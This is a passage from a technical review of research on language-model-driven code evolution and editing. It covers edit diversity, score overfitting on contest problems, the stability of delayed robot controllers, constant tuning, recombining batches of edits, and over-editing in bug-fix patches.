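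They ran 150 such chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs in 300 steps. In 87%, it produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so more than 93% of its edits either kept the current skeleton or returned to an earlier one. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

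For comparison, a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the language allowed plenty of variety.

Prompt wording had a large effect. Over 30 chains each, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 skeletons, and "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140. A model that keeps the structure when asked for a small change is arguably following the instruction. But other similar prompts gave very different results from one another, so it is hard to predict which prompt will produce new structures.

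Models differed just as much. At the extremes, both from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 6 programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced 301 programs, counting the starting one, and up to 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in the two models that Gurkan and colleagues could compare with and without it. They ran only one chain per model and prompt.

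The experiment did not test whether the programs worked, so it does not show how often edits repaired or damaged them. The language also had no numerical constants to tune. But the results fit the pattern in EvoTrace, where models changed details far more often than they changed the algorithm. The results also suggest that selection is not the main cause of that pattern.

### New programs instead of edits

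If models keep returning to the same structures, a long chain of edits may have little advantage over requesting a new program each time. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. One method requested independent programs and kept the best. The other worked in rounds and showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score.

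The independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little, but there was no sign that choosing parents by score gave it a clear advantage.

Novikov and colleagues had reached a different result with AlphaEvolve. When they gave the model the same starting program every time, it did worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The better of the two simple methods also built on earlier programs, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. AlphaEvolve also had a larger budget, which some problems may need. In 11 dimensions it found 593 touching spheres, against 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve.

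For one problem, changing the formulation had a larger effect than the choice of method, and no edit could have made that change. The task was to lower a bound in Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem by hand so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482.

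### Public and private contest scores

The score on the mathematical problems, such as circle packing, is usually the goal itself, but the public score on the contest problems only estimates how a program will do on AtCoder's private tests. For 30 combinations of framework and problem, Pelleriti and colleagues ran the private tests on both the starting program and the program with the best public score. The table counts the runs that improved on both the public and private tests, and those that improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones. The remaining runs did not change on the private tests.

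| Framework | Runs scored | Better on both | Worse on private tests | Largest private gain | Largest private loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | none | 45 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 489 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1,735 | 1,995 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2,194 | 1,610 |

The gains and losses are measured in AtCoder rating points. *ALE-Bench* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the problems, describes AtCoder's rating scale as divided into color tiers 400 points wide. A change of 1,600 points is four tiers, enough to move a program from brown, the second-lowest tier, to yellow, the third-highest.

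On the problem ahc024, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, but someone who saw only the public scores would have accepted both programs. Each framework was run only once, so this result does not show that OpenEvolve is safer, and OpenEvolve also had the largest loss of all, 1,995 points on ahc046.

Overall, nine runs improved on both sets of tests, nine got worse on the private tests and twelve stayed the same. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, although by their own counts three did. Six of the nine losses were under 70 points, one of them a single point, and differences that small may be noise. The three large losses are stronger evidence that a loop can select an edit that makes the program much worse.

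Held-out tests can also confirm a gain. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve a rule for dividing up the matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models, and set aside half of the input sizes they had collected to check the result. The new rule made the calculations 23% faster on average than the one experts had designed. They tested the scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after it was deployed in Google's data centers agreed with the simulation.

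## Gains and thresholds in robot controllers

Unlike an evolved program for circle packing, which runs once and returns an answer, a robot controller runs many times a second. Each time, it reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors. Its constants are mostly *gains*, which set how strongly it reacts to an error, and thresholds, which set when it switches from one behavior to another. Because each command moves the robot and so affects the next sensor reading, the effect of a bad constant can build up from step to step.

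### One gain, with and without a delay

Suppose a controller moves a robot's joint towards a target angle. Let *x*(*t*) be the joint's distance from the target at step *t*. At each step, the controller moves the joint back by *k* times the distance it measures:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*)·*x*(*t*).

With *k* = 0.5, half of the error remains after each step. Raising *k* to 1.1 makes the joint move slightly past the target but leaves only a tenth of the error, so the edit looks like a clear improvement.

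Now suppose that each measurement arrives one step late:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−1).

The table follows both versions from an error of 1, with the joint at rest beforehand.

| Step | *k* = 0.5, no delay | *k* = 1.1, no delay | *k* = 0.5, delay | *k* = 1.1, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 0.03 | about 0 | −0.13 | 1.43 |
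| 8 | 0.004 | about 0 | 0.06 | −1.69 |
| 11 | 0.0005 | about 0 | −0.02 | 1.98 |

With the delay, the same edit makes the joint swing further and further from the target. To find the limit, try solutions of the form *x*(*t*) = *z*ᵗ, which gives

*z*² − *z* + *k* = 0.

The error dies out only if both solutions for *z* have a size below 1. For *k* between 0 and 1/4, both are real numbers between 0 and 1. Above 1/4, they are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the error's swings change by a factor of √*k* per step. This factor is 0.71 at *k* = 0.5, so the swings shrink, and 1.05 at *k* = 1.1, so they grow. The system is therefore stable only for *k* between 0 and 1. The error dies out fastest at a gain of 1 without the delay and 0.25 with it.

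The line that sets *k* doesn't show the delay, which may come from a sensor routine in another file that returns the previous reading, so a reviewer who sees only the changed line cannot tell whether the edit is safe. A very short test would also miss the problem, because the delayed and undelayed versions give the same result after one step.

In realistic simulations, controllers can also fail when commands are delayed. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write controllers for simulated machines. On the hardest humanoid task, the best controller withstood pushes in 97% of test runs but passed only 82.5% of the runs with measurement noise and a one-step command delay, short of the required 90%. Because these runs combined noise and delay, the result does not show how much the delay contributed.

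### Tuning every number in the program

Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, let a language model write a controller's structure and left its numbers to a numerical optimizer. Let *R* be the total reward in a simulated run of 1,000 control steps. Their method looks for a structure *s* and parameters *θ* that solve a nested problem:

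max over *s* of [ max over *θ* of *R*(*s*(*θ*)) ].

The inner maximum is *T*(*s*) from the definition of the tuning gap. The search has five steps:

1. The system builds a prompt from a description of the task and two of the better programs so far.
2. The model writes a batch of new programs.
3. A script finds every number in each program and replaces it with `params[0]`, `params[1]` and so on.
4. An evolution strategy tunes these parameters for 100 iterations. In each one, it changes the current values at random, runs the simulation, and keeps the new values if they score at least as well.
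5. The system stores the better programs with their tuned values and scores. Programs that differ only in their numbers count as one, so the model does not see the same structure twice in a prompt.

In every task, the reward for a step is at most 1. In the pendulum task, the reward is 1 when the pendulum is nearly upright, and in the ball-in-a-cup task, it is 1 when the ball is in the cup. For the three walking robots, the reward is a tenth of the robot's speed in meters per second.

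| Task | Without tuning | With tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 533 | 591 | 1.1 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 | 1.3 |
| Cheetah (two legs) | 159.1 | 252 | 1.6 |
| Quadruped | 62.1 | 181.3 | 2.9 |
| Unitree A1 (four legs) | 33.8 | 152.5 | 4.5 |

Tuning helped in every task, and most on the four-legged robots. The A1's speed rose from roughly 0.3 to 1.5 meters per second.

Both versions had the same amount of time, 2 to 10 hours depending on the task, but the tuned version ran about a hundred times as many simulations per program. The extra simulations took little extra time because the processor tuned one batch while the graphics cards generated the next. Bosio and colleagues report that tuning cut the search steps needed to reach a given score more than tenfold. But each step is a round of program writing, and with a hundred simulations per program, a tenfold cut in rounds would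 still mean about ten times as many simulations. The paper also gives only one result per task and version and doesn't report the spread between repeated runs.

Other systems divide the work in a similar way. In *GenControl* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model proposed the structure of a controller for a voltage converter, and particle swarm optimization, another numerical search method, set its parameters. In *AI Control Scientist* (2026), the model chooses the optimizer's search range and the reward to maximize.

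The range allowed for a gain can matter a good deal. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026), Bayesian optimization lowered a tracking-error score by about 26.5%, but one gain ended at the top of its range. A wider range might have produced a better score or, as in the delay example, an unstable controller.

### Stronger models and separate tuners

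Bosio and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 Coder with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. A model that small may be unusually bad at choosing constants, so their results do not show that stronger models need the same help.

Stronger models do seem to choose better gains. In *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models the equations of 132 simulated systems, such as coupled masses on springs, and up to three attempts at each. The GPT model succeeded on 94.8% and the Qwen model on 50.0%. The researchers traced the gap mainly to the choice of gains and to mechanisms that limit the first large swings. Their standard for success was lenient, though. The system had to settle within 2% of its target, but it could first overshoot the target by up to 100%.

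A workable gain can be far from the best one. Shu, Chen and Li (*Numbers Beat Words*, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on four connected water tanks, where each pump mainly affects the tank that the other pump would be expected to control. They scored controllers by tracking error plus a penalty for pump movement, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pumps left alone | 22.7 |
| Qwen, given only the scores of its attempts | 29.7 |
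| Local numerical search from balanced gains | 28.0 |
| Qwen, given measurements of how the pumps interact | 16.9 |
| The same, followed by local search | 12.0 |
| Classical data-driven method, followed by local search | 11.1 |

Qwen and local search, each working alone, chose gains that performed worse than no control. When local search started from a good region supplied by Qwen, it improved the result in all ten runs. But the prompt accounted for some of this success, since it instructed Qwen to emphasize one loop and included a sample answer with gains of the right general pattern. When Shu and colleagues neutralized these hints, Qwen still beat the naive methods but no longer reliably found that pattern.

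The best evidence on recent models comes from ControlHarbor. Wei and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 an hour to write each controller as a single file without neural networks. In three walking tasks, the controller had to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of the reward of a neural network trained for the same robot. Agents passed in 7 of 27 sessions with a ready-made tuner and in 8 of 27 without one.

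The agents often needed numerical search, but they did not need the supplied tuner. On the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker, most of the successful controllers used gains that an agent had found with its own CMA-ES or random search code. On the humanoid, agents set the gains by hand or with the tuner. A strong coding agent can therefore write the search code and decide when to use it, whereas Bosio and colleagues had to build the search step into their system.

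Some of the tuned controllers failed when conditions changed. The best hopper controller earned 98% of the neural network's reward and stayed upright in all 16 test runs under normal conditions, but it fell in every run with a heavier body, less friction, weaker motors or stronger gravity. Some controllers with a more conventional design also fell when the task had rewarded only speed. When the task also required robustness, two of nine humanoid sessions produced a controller that passed at least 94% of the runs under every change tested. A tuner improves only what the evaluator scores, so a simulation that leaves out a delay would not penalize a gain that fails when the delay is present.

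The number of test runs matters too. Agents could check their work on five starting conditions, and the final grade used 40 others. Of the 115 sessions that failed, 42 had passed on all five in the agent's last check. If a controller fails with probability *q*, it passes *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is 45% for five runs and 7% for 40. A controller that fails almost half the time therefore still has a 5% chance of passing all five visible runs.

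Agents did better when they began with a working controller. On two faster walking tasks, they passed in 7 of 8 and 7 of 9 sessions when they started from a controller that had passed the next easier task, compared with 4 of 9 and 2 of 10 when they started from a file that did nothing. An existing program can evidently help even when the agent did not write it, but this comparison does not measure how often edits damaged the program.

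### Refitting constants after the physics changes

Tuning can also repair a controller after its environment changes, as long as its structure still fits. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs to play Flappy Bird and then changed the game's physics. In the five cases where a program failed, they kept its structure and refitted only its constants. Three programs then survived the full 20,000 steps. None of the refitted programs could handle reversed gravity, which needs different logic.

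In six Atari games, Haiku set its own constants and revised its latest program after each game. In Pong, one program steered the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. Haiku changed the target to the ball's predicted height five steps ahead and halved the distance at which the paddle stopped moving. The score rose from −8 to +18.

Many other revisions lowered the score, although none caused an error or an invalid move. Of 360 games, 28% scored more than 25% below the previous game. Ahmed and colleagues also report that 72% scored below the best so far, but about 82% would do so if 20 programs were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. The 72% figure is therefore limited evidence of damage, and because it is slightly lower than 82%, some revisions probably helped. Scores from single games are noisy. The system also kept a copy of the best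 program, so a bad revision could not erase it.

### Edits based on recorded runs

A score alone gives a model little information about which constant to change. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to evolve programs that land a simulated spacecraft, with no separate tuner. The programs used thresholds such as "fire the main engine below height 0.2 if the descent speed exceeds 0.2". The average reward was 66.6 when the prompt included statistics, a description of how landings had failed and hints about the task. Two methods with simpler prompts reached 9.1 and 6.2 with the same number of model calls. Rewards varied widely over the five runs of each method, and the experiment did not test the failure reports separately from the hints.

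GPT-4o's best program reached 143.6 with more than four times as many calls. In ControlHarbor, every session passed both spacecraft tasks, and the best controllers scored 274 and 281. The newer agents could also run their own experiments for an hour, so the models alone don't explain the difference in scores.

*HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a humanoid robot. GPT-5.4 wrote programs that set the robot's walking speed, hand positions and body height, while a fixed neural network moved the joints. After a failed run, the model wrote code to summarize the recorded numbers and choose video frames, diagnosed the problem, and proposed a small edit. The edited program replaced the current one only if it had a higher success rate over 100 simulated starts. The process stopped after three failed attempts in a row.

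The table gives success rates on 100 held-out starts. Each figure is the average for the best of ten independently written programs. The columns are for two joint-control networks.

| Task | Network 1, before → after edits | Network 2, before → after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under low gates | 100% → 100% | – |
| Pass through narrow gates | 67% → 96% | 66% → 98% |
| Push a button | 74% → 80% | 49% → 86% |
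| Push a box to a target | 49% → 89% | 46% → 62% |
| Lift a box | 45% → 76% | 11% → 25% |

The edits raised the average in every case that had room to improve, without a numerical tuner. The acceptance rule accounts for part of this improvement.

On a physical robot, one button-pushing program succeeded in 20% of trials, down from 90% in simulation. GPT-5.4 found that the hand stopped a few centimeters short of the button, and added a margin that moved the hand's target further in. A later edit enlarged the margin and made the hand press for longer. Success rose to 50%, then 60%, then 90%. Each version had only ten trials, so the step from 50% to 60% could easily be luck, but the overall rise is too large for that.

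This took four proposed edits and about 40 trials. A tuner running 100 iterations of ten trials each would have needed 1,000 trials. When trials take a lot of effort, a correct diagnosis can save far more of it than a better search method.

GPT-5.4 diagnosed failures less reliably when the robot had to lift a box. With the second network, the hands often swept against the box and knocked it off its stand. GPT-5.4 identified that the box had fallen but not that the path of the arms was the cause, so its edits never fixed the problem. When Choi and colleagues added a short hint about the geometry, success rose from 24.9% to 72.3%. The program could already express the right movement before the hint, so the earlier edits fell short because of the diagnosis.

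### Named intermediate values

Named intermediate values can also make a controller easier to check. If the controller computes a motor command in one long formula, the log contains only the sensor readings and the command. A reviewer can see which step went wrong if the controller first computes and logs values such as `speed_error` and `lateral_offset`.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a revision method around such values in *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*. GPT-5-mini writes a structure for a simulated racing car, and a learning algorithm fits the structure's numbers to one human demonstration. The car then drives while the program logs every named value at each step in a table. The model uses the program and the column names to write tests of what the car should do, then revises the structure after seeing the results.

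One test asked whether the car steered back towards the center after leaving the track. In a run of 1,000 steps, the car was off the track for 74 and steered towards the center in only 11 of them. The total score could not have located this fault. GPT-5-mini changed the program so that the steering correction grew with the distance beyond the edge:

new correction = old correction × (1 + *r* × distance beyond the edge),

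where the learning algorithm fits *r*, which cannot be negative. This edit changes the structure, because no value of the old constants would have made the correction stronger only off the track.

Another test checked the sign of a coefficient. The program was supposed to slow down when the wheels slipped, but the fitted coefficient was +0.17, which raised the target speed instead. A separate test recomputed the target speed from the logged values and found no arithmetic error, so the fault lay in the coefficient or in the measure of slip. The model revised the measure twice, but the coefficient stayed positive, so the model forced it to be zero or negative. The next fit gave −0.0039, so slip may now hardly affect the speed. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the demonstration did not support the slip rule.

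Over ten seeds, the revisions raised the average return from 766.5 to 882.0, compared with 871.0 for the human driver. When GPT-5-mini revised the program without results from running it, the return collapsed. When it received the whole table instead of test results, the return dropped to 415.4 at the second revision before recovering. With test results, the return stayed above 839, but this comparison covers only one series of revisions for each kind of feedback.

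Better structure mattered less after long numerical training. After 2,000 more practice runs of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the numbers by trial and error, the original structure scored 901.1 and the revised one 906.5, a difference too small to show that either was better. The revised structure scored 900.5 after only 400 practice runs, so its main advantage was needing less training.

Names and thresholds help a reader only if they match what the program does. One condition in Bosio and colleagues' tuned ball-in-cup program tests whether a distance is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the condition is always true and tuning has in effect removed it. Their cheetah program stores three sensor readings under the name `vel`, although the program's description of its inputs lists all three as positions. The tuned program still moved the cheetah forward at 2.5 meters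 per second, because the optimizer could find useful gains regardless of the name. But someone who trusted the name while looking for a fault would mistake positions for velocities.

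## Several edits accepted or rejected together

In one edit to its Pong program, Haiku moved the paddle's target and halved the paddle's stopping distance. The score rose, but the two changes were scored only together, so one of them may have hurt. More than half of the edits that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded combined exactly two types of change. Coding agents also fix bugs with patches that change several places in a project, and each patch passes or fails the tests as a whole.

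### The arithmetic of a batch

Suppose a model proposes edits A, B and C, which on their own would change a program's score by +3, +2 and −6. If their effects add up, the possible combinations give these results:

| Edits applied | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | +3 |
| B | +2 |
| C | −6 |
| A and B | +5 |
| A and C | −3 |
| B and C | −4 |
| A, B and C | −1 |

An acceptance rule that tests only the full batch rejects it, because the score falls by 1. This also discards edits A and B, which together would have raised the score by 5.

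If C's effect is −1 instead of −6, the full batch raises the score by 4, so the rule accepts it. The improved program still scores one point less than it would without C.

Larger batches are more likely to contain a harmful edit. If each of *n* independent edits has a probability *q* of doing harm, the probability that none does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For eight edits, each with a 20% chance of harm, this is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A batch of eight would contain 1.6 harmful edits on average.

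With a pass/fail evaluator, a single edit that breaks the program usually makes the whole batch fail. The damage rate for a batch of n edits is then 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ, where β is the rate for one edit. Eight edits that each break a working program 5% of the time would together break it 34% of the time.

### HERO's search over combinations

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) named the first of these problems the *weakest-link effect* in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination*. It occurs when one harmful edit makes an optimizer discard a batch that also contains good ones. The name fits pass/fail tests best, since good edits can outweigh a small loss when the batch is judged by a score, as in the second example.

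Their method, HERO, tests combinations of edits in four steps:

1. The model receives the task description and the incumbent program, but no scores. It proposes as many small search/replace edits as it likes, and no two may change the same lines.
2. HERO applies each edit alone and discards any that makes the program crash.
3. It scores combinations of the remaining edits. If there are few edits it tries every combination, and otherwise it tries a random sample.
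4. The combination with the highest score becomes the new incumbent.

HERO would keep A and B in the example with +3, +2 and −6. HERO uses the edit format that often broke working programs in blind bug fixing, but the evaluator can remove bad edits one by one.

Fu and colleagues withhold the scores because it is hard to infer from one number which part of a program to change. They prove that if a program's quality could translate into a score in any way, no finite list of scores would determine which of two untested programs is better. They note that this doesn't hold if programs of similar quality must have similar scores. When they removed the scored examples from OpenEvolve's prompts, its performance changed little. The value of scores probably depends on the task, since Huai and colleagues found that a model tuned hyperparameters worse when its earlier results were hidden.

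The clearest gains came in Othello and Battleship. In Othello, the evolved program played an easy or a hard opponent, and the score is its win rate. In Battleship, it searched for hidden ships on a smaller or a larger grid, and the score is the share of shots that hit. All methods in the table used Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model and had the same number of rounds.

| Task | HERO | ShinkaEvolve | OpenEvolve | Best of several independent programs |
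|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, easy | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Othello, hard | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Battleship, easy | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Battleship, hard | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The results were similar with two other models. Against the hard Othello opponent, HERO won 95% of games with DeepSeek-v3.2, while the better of the two rival frameworks won 28%. With Kimi K2, HERO won 93% and the better rival won 65%. Against the easy opponent, the three methods were about equal.

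HERO's results in the other three domains were as follows:

- **Circle packing.** The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. HERO reached a sum of 2.60 in fewer rounds than the other methods and used the fewest tokens per round.
- **Agent design.** HERO improved a program that uses a language model to solve problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. On contests from two earlier years, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 28.7%. The other optimizers also exceeded 27%, so HERO's lead was about one problem in 60. Its program needed an average of 2.15 model calls, compared with 4 for ShinkaEvolve's and 5 for OpenEvolve's.
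- **Path planning.** On two maps, HERO's search program found paths about as short as those of A\*, a standard search algorithm, but examined fewer positions: 142 against 264 on one map and 132 against 320 on the other. OpenEvolve's program examined 361 and 491.

When Fu and colleagues made HERO apply every batch of edits as a whole, its win rate against the hard Othello opponent fell from 0.85 to 0.44, and its score on hard Battleship fell from 0.28 to 0.16. This supports the idea that harmful edits were spoiling otherwise good batches. But 0.44 is still far above OpenEvolve's 0.15, so HERO's lead also had other causes. One was that it always started from the best program so far. Without this, its Othello win rate fell to 0.63.

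The comparisons also favor HERO because one of its rounds can include dozens of evaluator runs. Fu and colleagues counted rounds and tokens but did not give each method the same number of runs. The experiment that applied every batch whole also used fewer runs, so it doesn't separate the benefit of removing bad edits from the benefit of more attempts.

### Edits that depend on each other

Fu and colleagues justify HERO by assuming that the effects of separate edits roughly add up. If they added up exactly, the evaluator could score each edit alone, and the best batch would contain every edit with a positive effect. For A, B and C, that takes three runs instead of the eight needed to try every combination. Trying combinations is therefore mainly useful when edits interact.

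They argue that edits to different lines cannot interfere with each other. The order of such edits makes no difference, but their effects can still depend on each other. In the thermostat program, one edit could rename the function `average` in its definition, and another could change the name where `next_state` calls it. The program crashes with either edit alone but works with both. HERO would discard both in its second step, unless the model had written them as a single edit.

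Two edits that each improve a controller can also make it worse when combined. Suppose the robot joint with the one-step delay has an effective gain of 0.2, and two edits in different files each double it. In the long run, the original controller leaves 72% of the error after each step. Either edit alone reduces this to 63%, but both together raise the gain to 0.8 and leave 89%. HERO would handle this case correctly because it also tests the pair, whereas a rule that scored each edit separately would accept both.

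Strong interactions between edits occur in real programs. *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization* (Liou, Awan and colleagues, 2022) used random changes and selection, without a language model, to speed up an expert-tuned program that compares DNA sequences. The best version contained 1,394 edits, but only 17 of them mattered much. Five of these worked independently and together improved performance by 7%. The other twelve depended on each other and improved it by 17%.

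Most of that 17% came from a group of four edits that changed how threads shared data. One of the four worked on its own. Two others made the program fail unless the first was present, and the fourth needed the other three. The search found the first edit early but took 221 generations to complete the group. HERO's crash filter would probably have discarded three of the four.

Liou and colleagues found no important interactions between edits in an untuned version of the same program or in a simulation of viral infection. They changed low-level instructions, and suggest that ordinary programming languages may limit interactions by encouraging programmers to divide code into modules. In *MAGPIE* (2022), another system without a language model, edits from different kinds of search often combined well. Combining changes to compiler settings, algorithm settings and code made some programs up to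 10% faster than the best single kind of change did.

### Evaluator runs and lucky scores

A batch of *n* edits has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 32 for five edits, 256 for eight and over a million for twenty. The autoresearch training script takes five minutes per run, so testing all combinations of eight edits would take more than 21 hours, compared with 40 minutes for testing the eight edits separately. Liou and colleagues tried every combination of their twelve interdependent edits, but they doubt that this would work for many more than twenty. HERO's random samples require fewer runs but may miss the best combination.

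Trying many combinations also makes lucky scores more likely. Suppose five edits have no effect on a program that wins half its games. If HERO plays 20 games with each of the 32 combinations, the highest win rate will average about 73%. With 1,000 games each, it will average about 53%.

Fu and colleagues observed this bias when they varied the number of Othello games per combination. With only a few games, the win rate was close to 100% during selection but lower in separate test games. The test win rate rose quickly as they added games, then leveled off. They point out that HERO only needs to rank combinations correctly, not score them accurately. A few games are enough for that when one combination is clearly better, but they cannot separate two edits whose effects differ by a point or two.

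### Unneeded blocks in successful patches

Patches for real bugs also combine several edits, and a patch can pass its tests even if it includes changes the fix did not need. Goel and colleagues tested 7,660 patches by reverting one block at a time. These were the 6,728 bug fixes described earlier and 932 patches from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks in five languages.

The earlier figure of 11% unneeded code blocks is an average over the bug-fix patches, and it understates the share in larger ones. More than half of the patches had only one code block, which always counts as needed because reverting it would restore the bug. Across all patches together, 3,987 of about 15,190 code blocks (26%) were unneeded. In patches with at least two code blocks, an average of about 25% were unneeded for agents and 27% for the projects' own developers. On DeepSWE, the averages were 20% for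 agents and 21% for developers.

By this test, then, agents were no worse than developers. But a block that the tests do not need may still matter. Goel and colleagues had a language model write extra checks for the unneeded blocks and compared the results with the developers' patches:

| Effect of the agent's "unneeded" block | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Same behavior as the developers' patch | 35.5% |
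| Behavior that the developers' patch did not add | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or different from the developers' patch either way | 8.4% |
| No effect in any check | 11.5% |

The blocks in the first row were probably useful parts of the fix that the tests had missed. Those in the second row, the larger group, resemble the accepted −1 edit, although added behavior isn't always harmful. Counting the first-row blocks as needed produces the 4.5-point gap in the developers' favor mentioned earlier, which widens to 11 points in patches with several code blocks.

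Tests may miss harmful changes to constants more often than harmful changes to logic. When Goel and colleagues inserted small bugs into the agents' code, the benchmark's tests caught 88.5% of altered conditions but only 66.3% of altered constants, the lowest rate of the eight types of bug they tried.

Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded blocks as part of the intended fix and only 154 (about 4%) while exploring or debugging. Cleaning up debugging code would therefore remove very little of the unneeded code.

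### Removing blocks from finished patches

Goel and colleagues tried to remove unneeded code without using the benchmark's hidden tests, which a programmer would not have. In one method, a model reviewed each block of a patch written by itself or a related model, and dropped the blocks it could not justify. In the other, called *pruning*, a program reverted a block whenever the visible tests still passed without it. The table uses the stricter definition of "unneeded", which includes the behavior checks.

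| Method | Unneeded blocks removed | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews the patch | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests and the project's existing tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning with both sets of tests removed about two-thirds of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. No visible test checked the behavior of most of the blocks removed by mistake.

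The 89.1% figure also understates the damage, because pruning never removed a patch's last code block and 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one. All the failures must have come from the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change. When a block was removed only if both the model and the tests indicated it was unneeded, 98.3% of patches still worked, but this method found only 27.1% of the unneeded blocks.

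Using the stricter definition, Goel and colleagues removed all 2,717 unneeded blocks at once, and 99.8% of the patches still passed. Blocks that could be removed individually could therefore nearly always be removed together, which is good evidence that they rarely interacted. The useful parts of a fix may still depend on each other, since a patch often needs several of its blocks to work at all.

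### Large rewrites for small bugs

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, reached a less favorable conclusion about models' edits. They inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 correct Python functions, which averaged about ten lines of executable code, so they knew a minimal fix for every function. Half of these fixes changed a single *token*, such as a number or an operator.

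To measure over-editing, they counted the tokens that a model had to insert, delete or replace, and divided by the length of the longer version. If *d* is this distance, the excess is

*E* = *d*(model's version, buggy version) − *d*(correct version, buggy version).

An excess of zero means the model's edit was as large as the known fix. The average excess over 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting was 0.195, so a typical working repair changed about a fifth of the function beyond what was necessary. To fix one bug that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to check and clean the input. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

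Zhu and colleagues also took working repairs from five models and had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 with the greatest excess. It found extra checks or fallbacks in 64% of them and rewritten data flow in 63%. It also found that 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, which could break code that relied on them.

The researchers then added one clause to the request, asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and edits were smaller in all 50 combinations. The share of functions repaired rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, with gains in 40 of the 50. Making fewer unnecessary changes may have reduced the chance of breaking something, but the experiment did not isolate the reason.

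A stricter limit reduced Qwen3-14B's excess further. The excess was 0.123 with the ordinary request, 0.074 with the clause and 0.024 when the prompt allowed only three changed lines, while the success rate stayed at about 79% to 80%. A three-line limit suited these bugs but would prevent many real fixes.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies counting different things. If a model replaced a whole function to fix one wrong operator, Zhu and colleagues would record a large excess. Goel and colleagues would probably treat the rewrite as one block, find that reverting it brings back the bug, and count it as fully needed. Goel and colleagues' method detects separate additions but can miss unnecessary changes inside a necessary block.

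The two studies also used different baselines, and their tasks encouraged different kinds of edits. Zhu and colleagues compared each repair with a known tiny fix, while Goel and colleagues compared agents with developers, whose patches also contained unneeded code. Models in the first study returned a complete function when asked to "fix and complete" it, which made rewriting easy. Agents in the second used editing tools in large projects, where the real fixes were often larger.

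Patch size alone would have made the agents look worse. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) studied 28 systems on the same set of Python bugs. The median system's successful patches contained 122% more changes than the developers' patches. Goel and colleagues found a similar ratio, with the median model changing 2.33 times as many lines. But most of the extra edits were tests and documentation, and agents changed slightly fewer lines of code than developers did.

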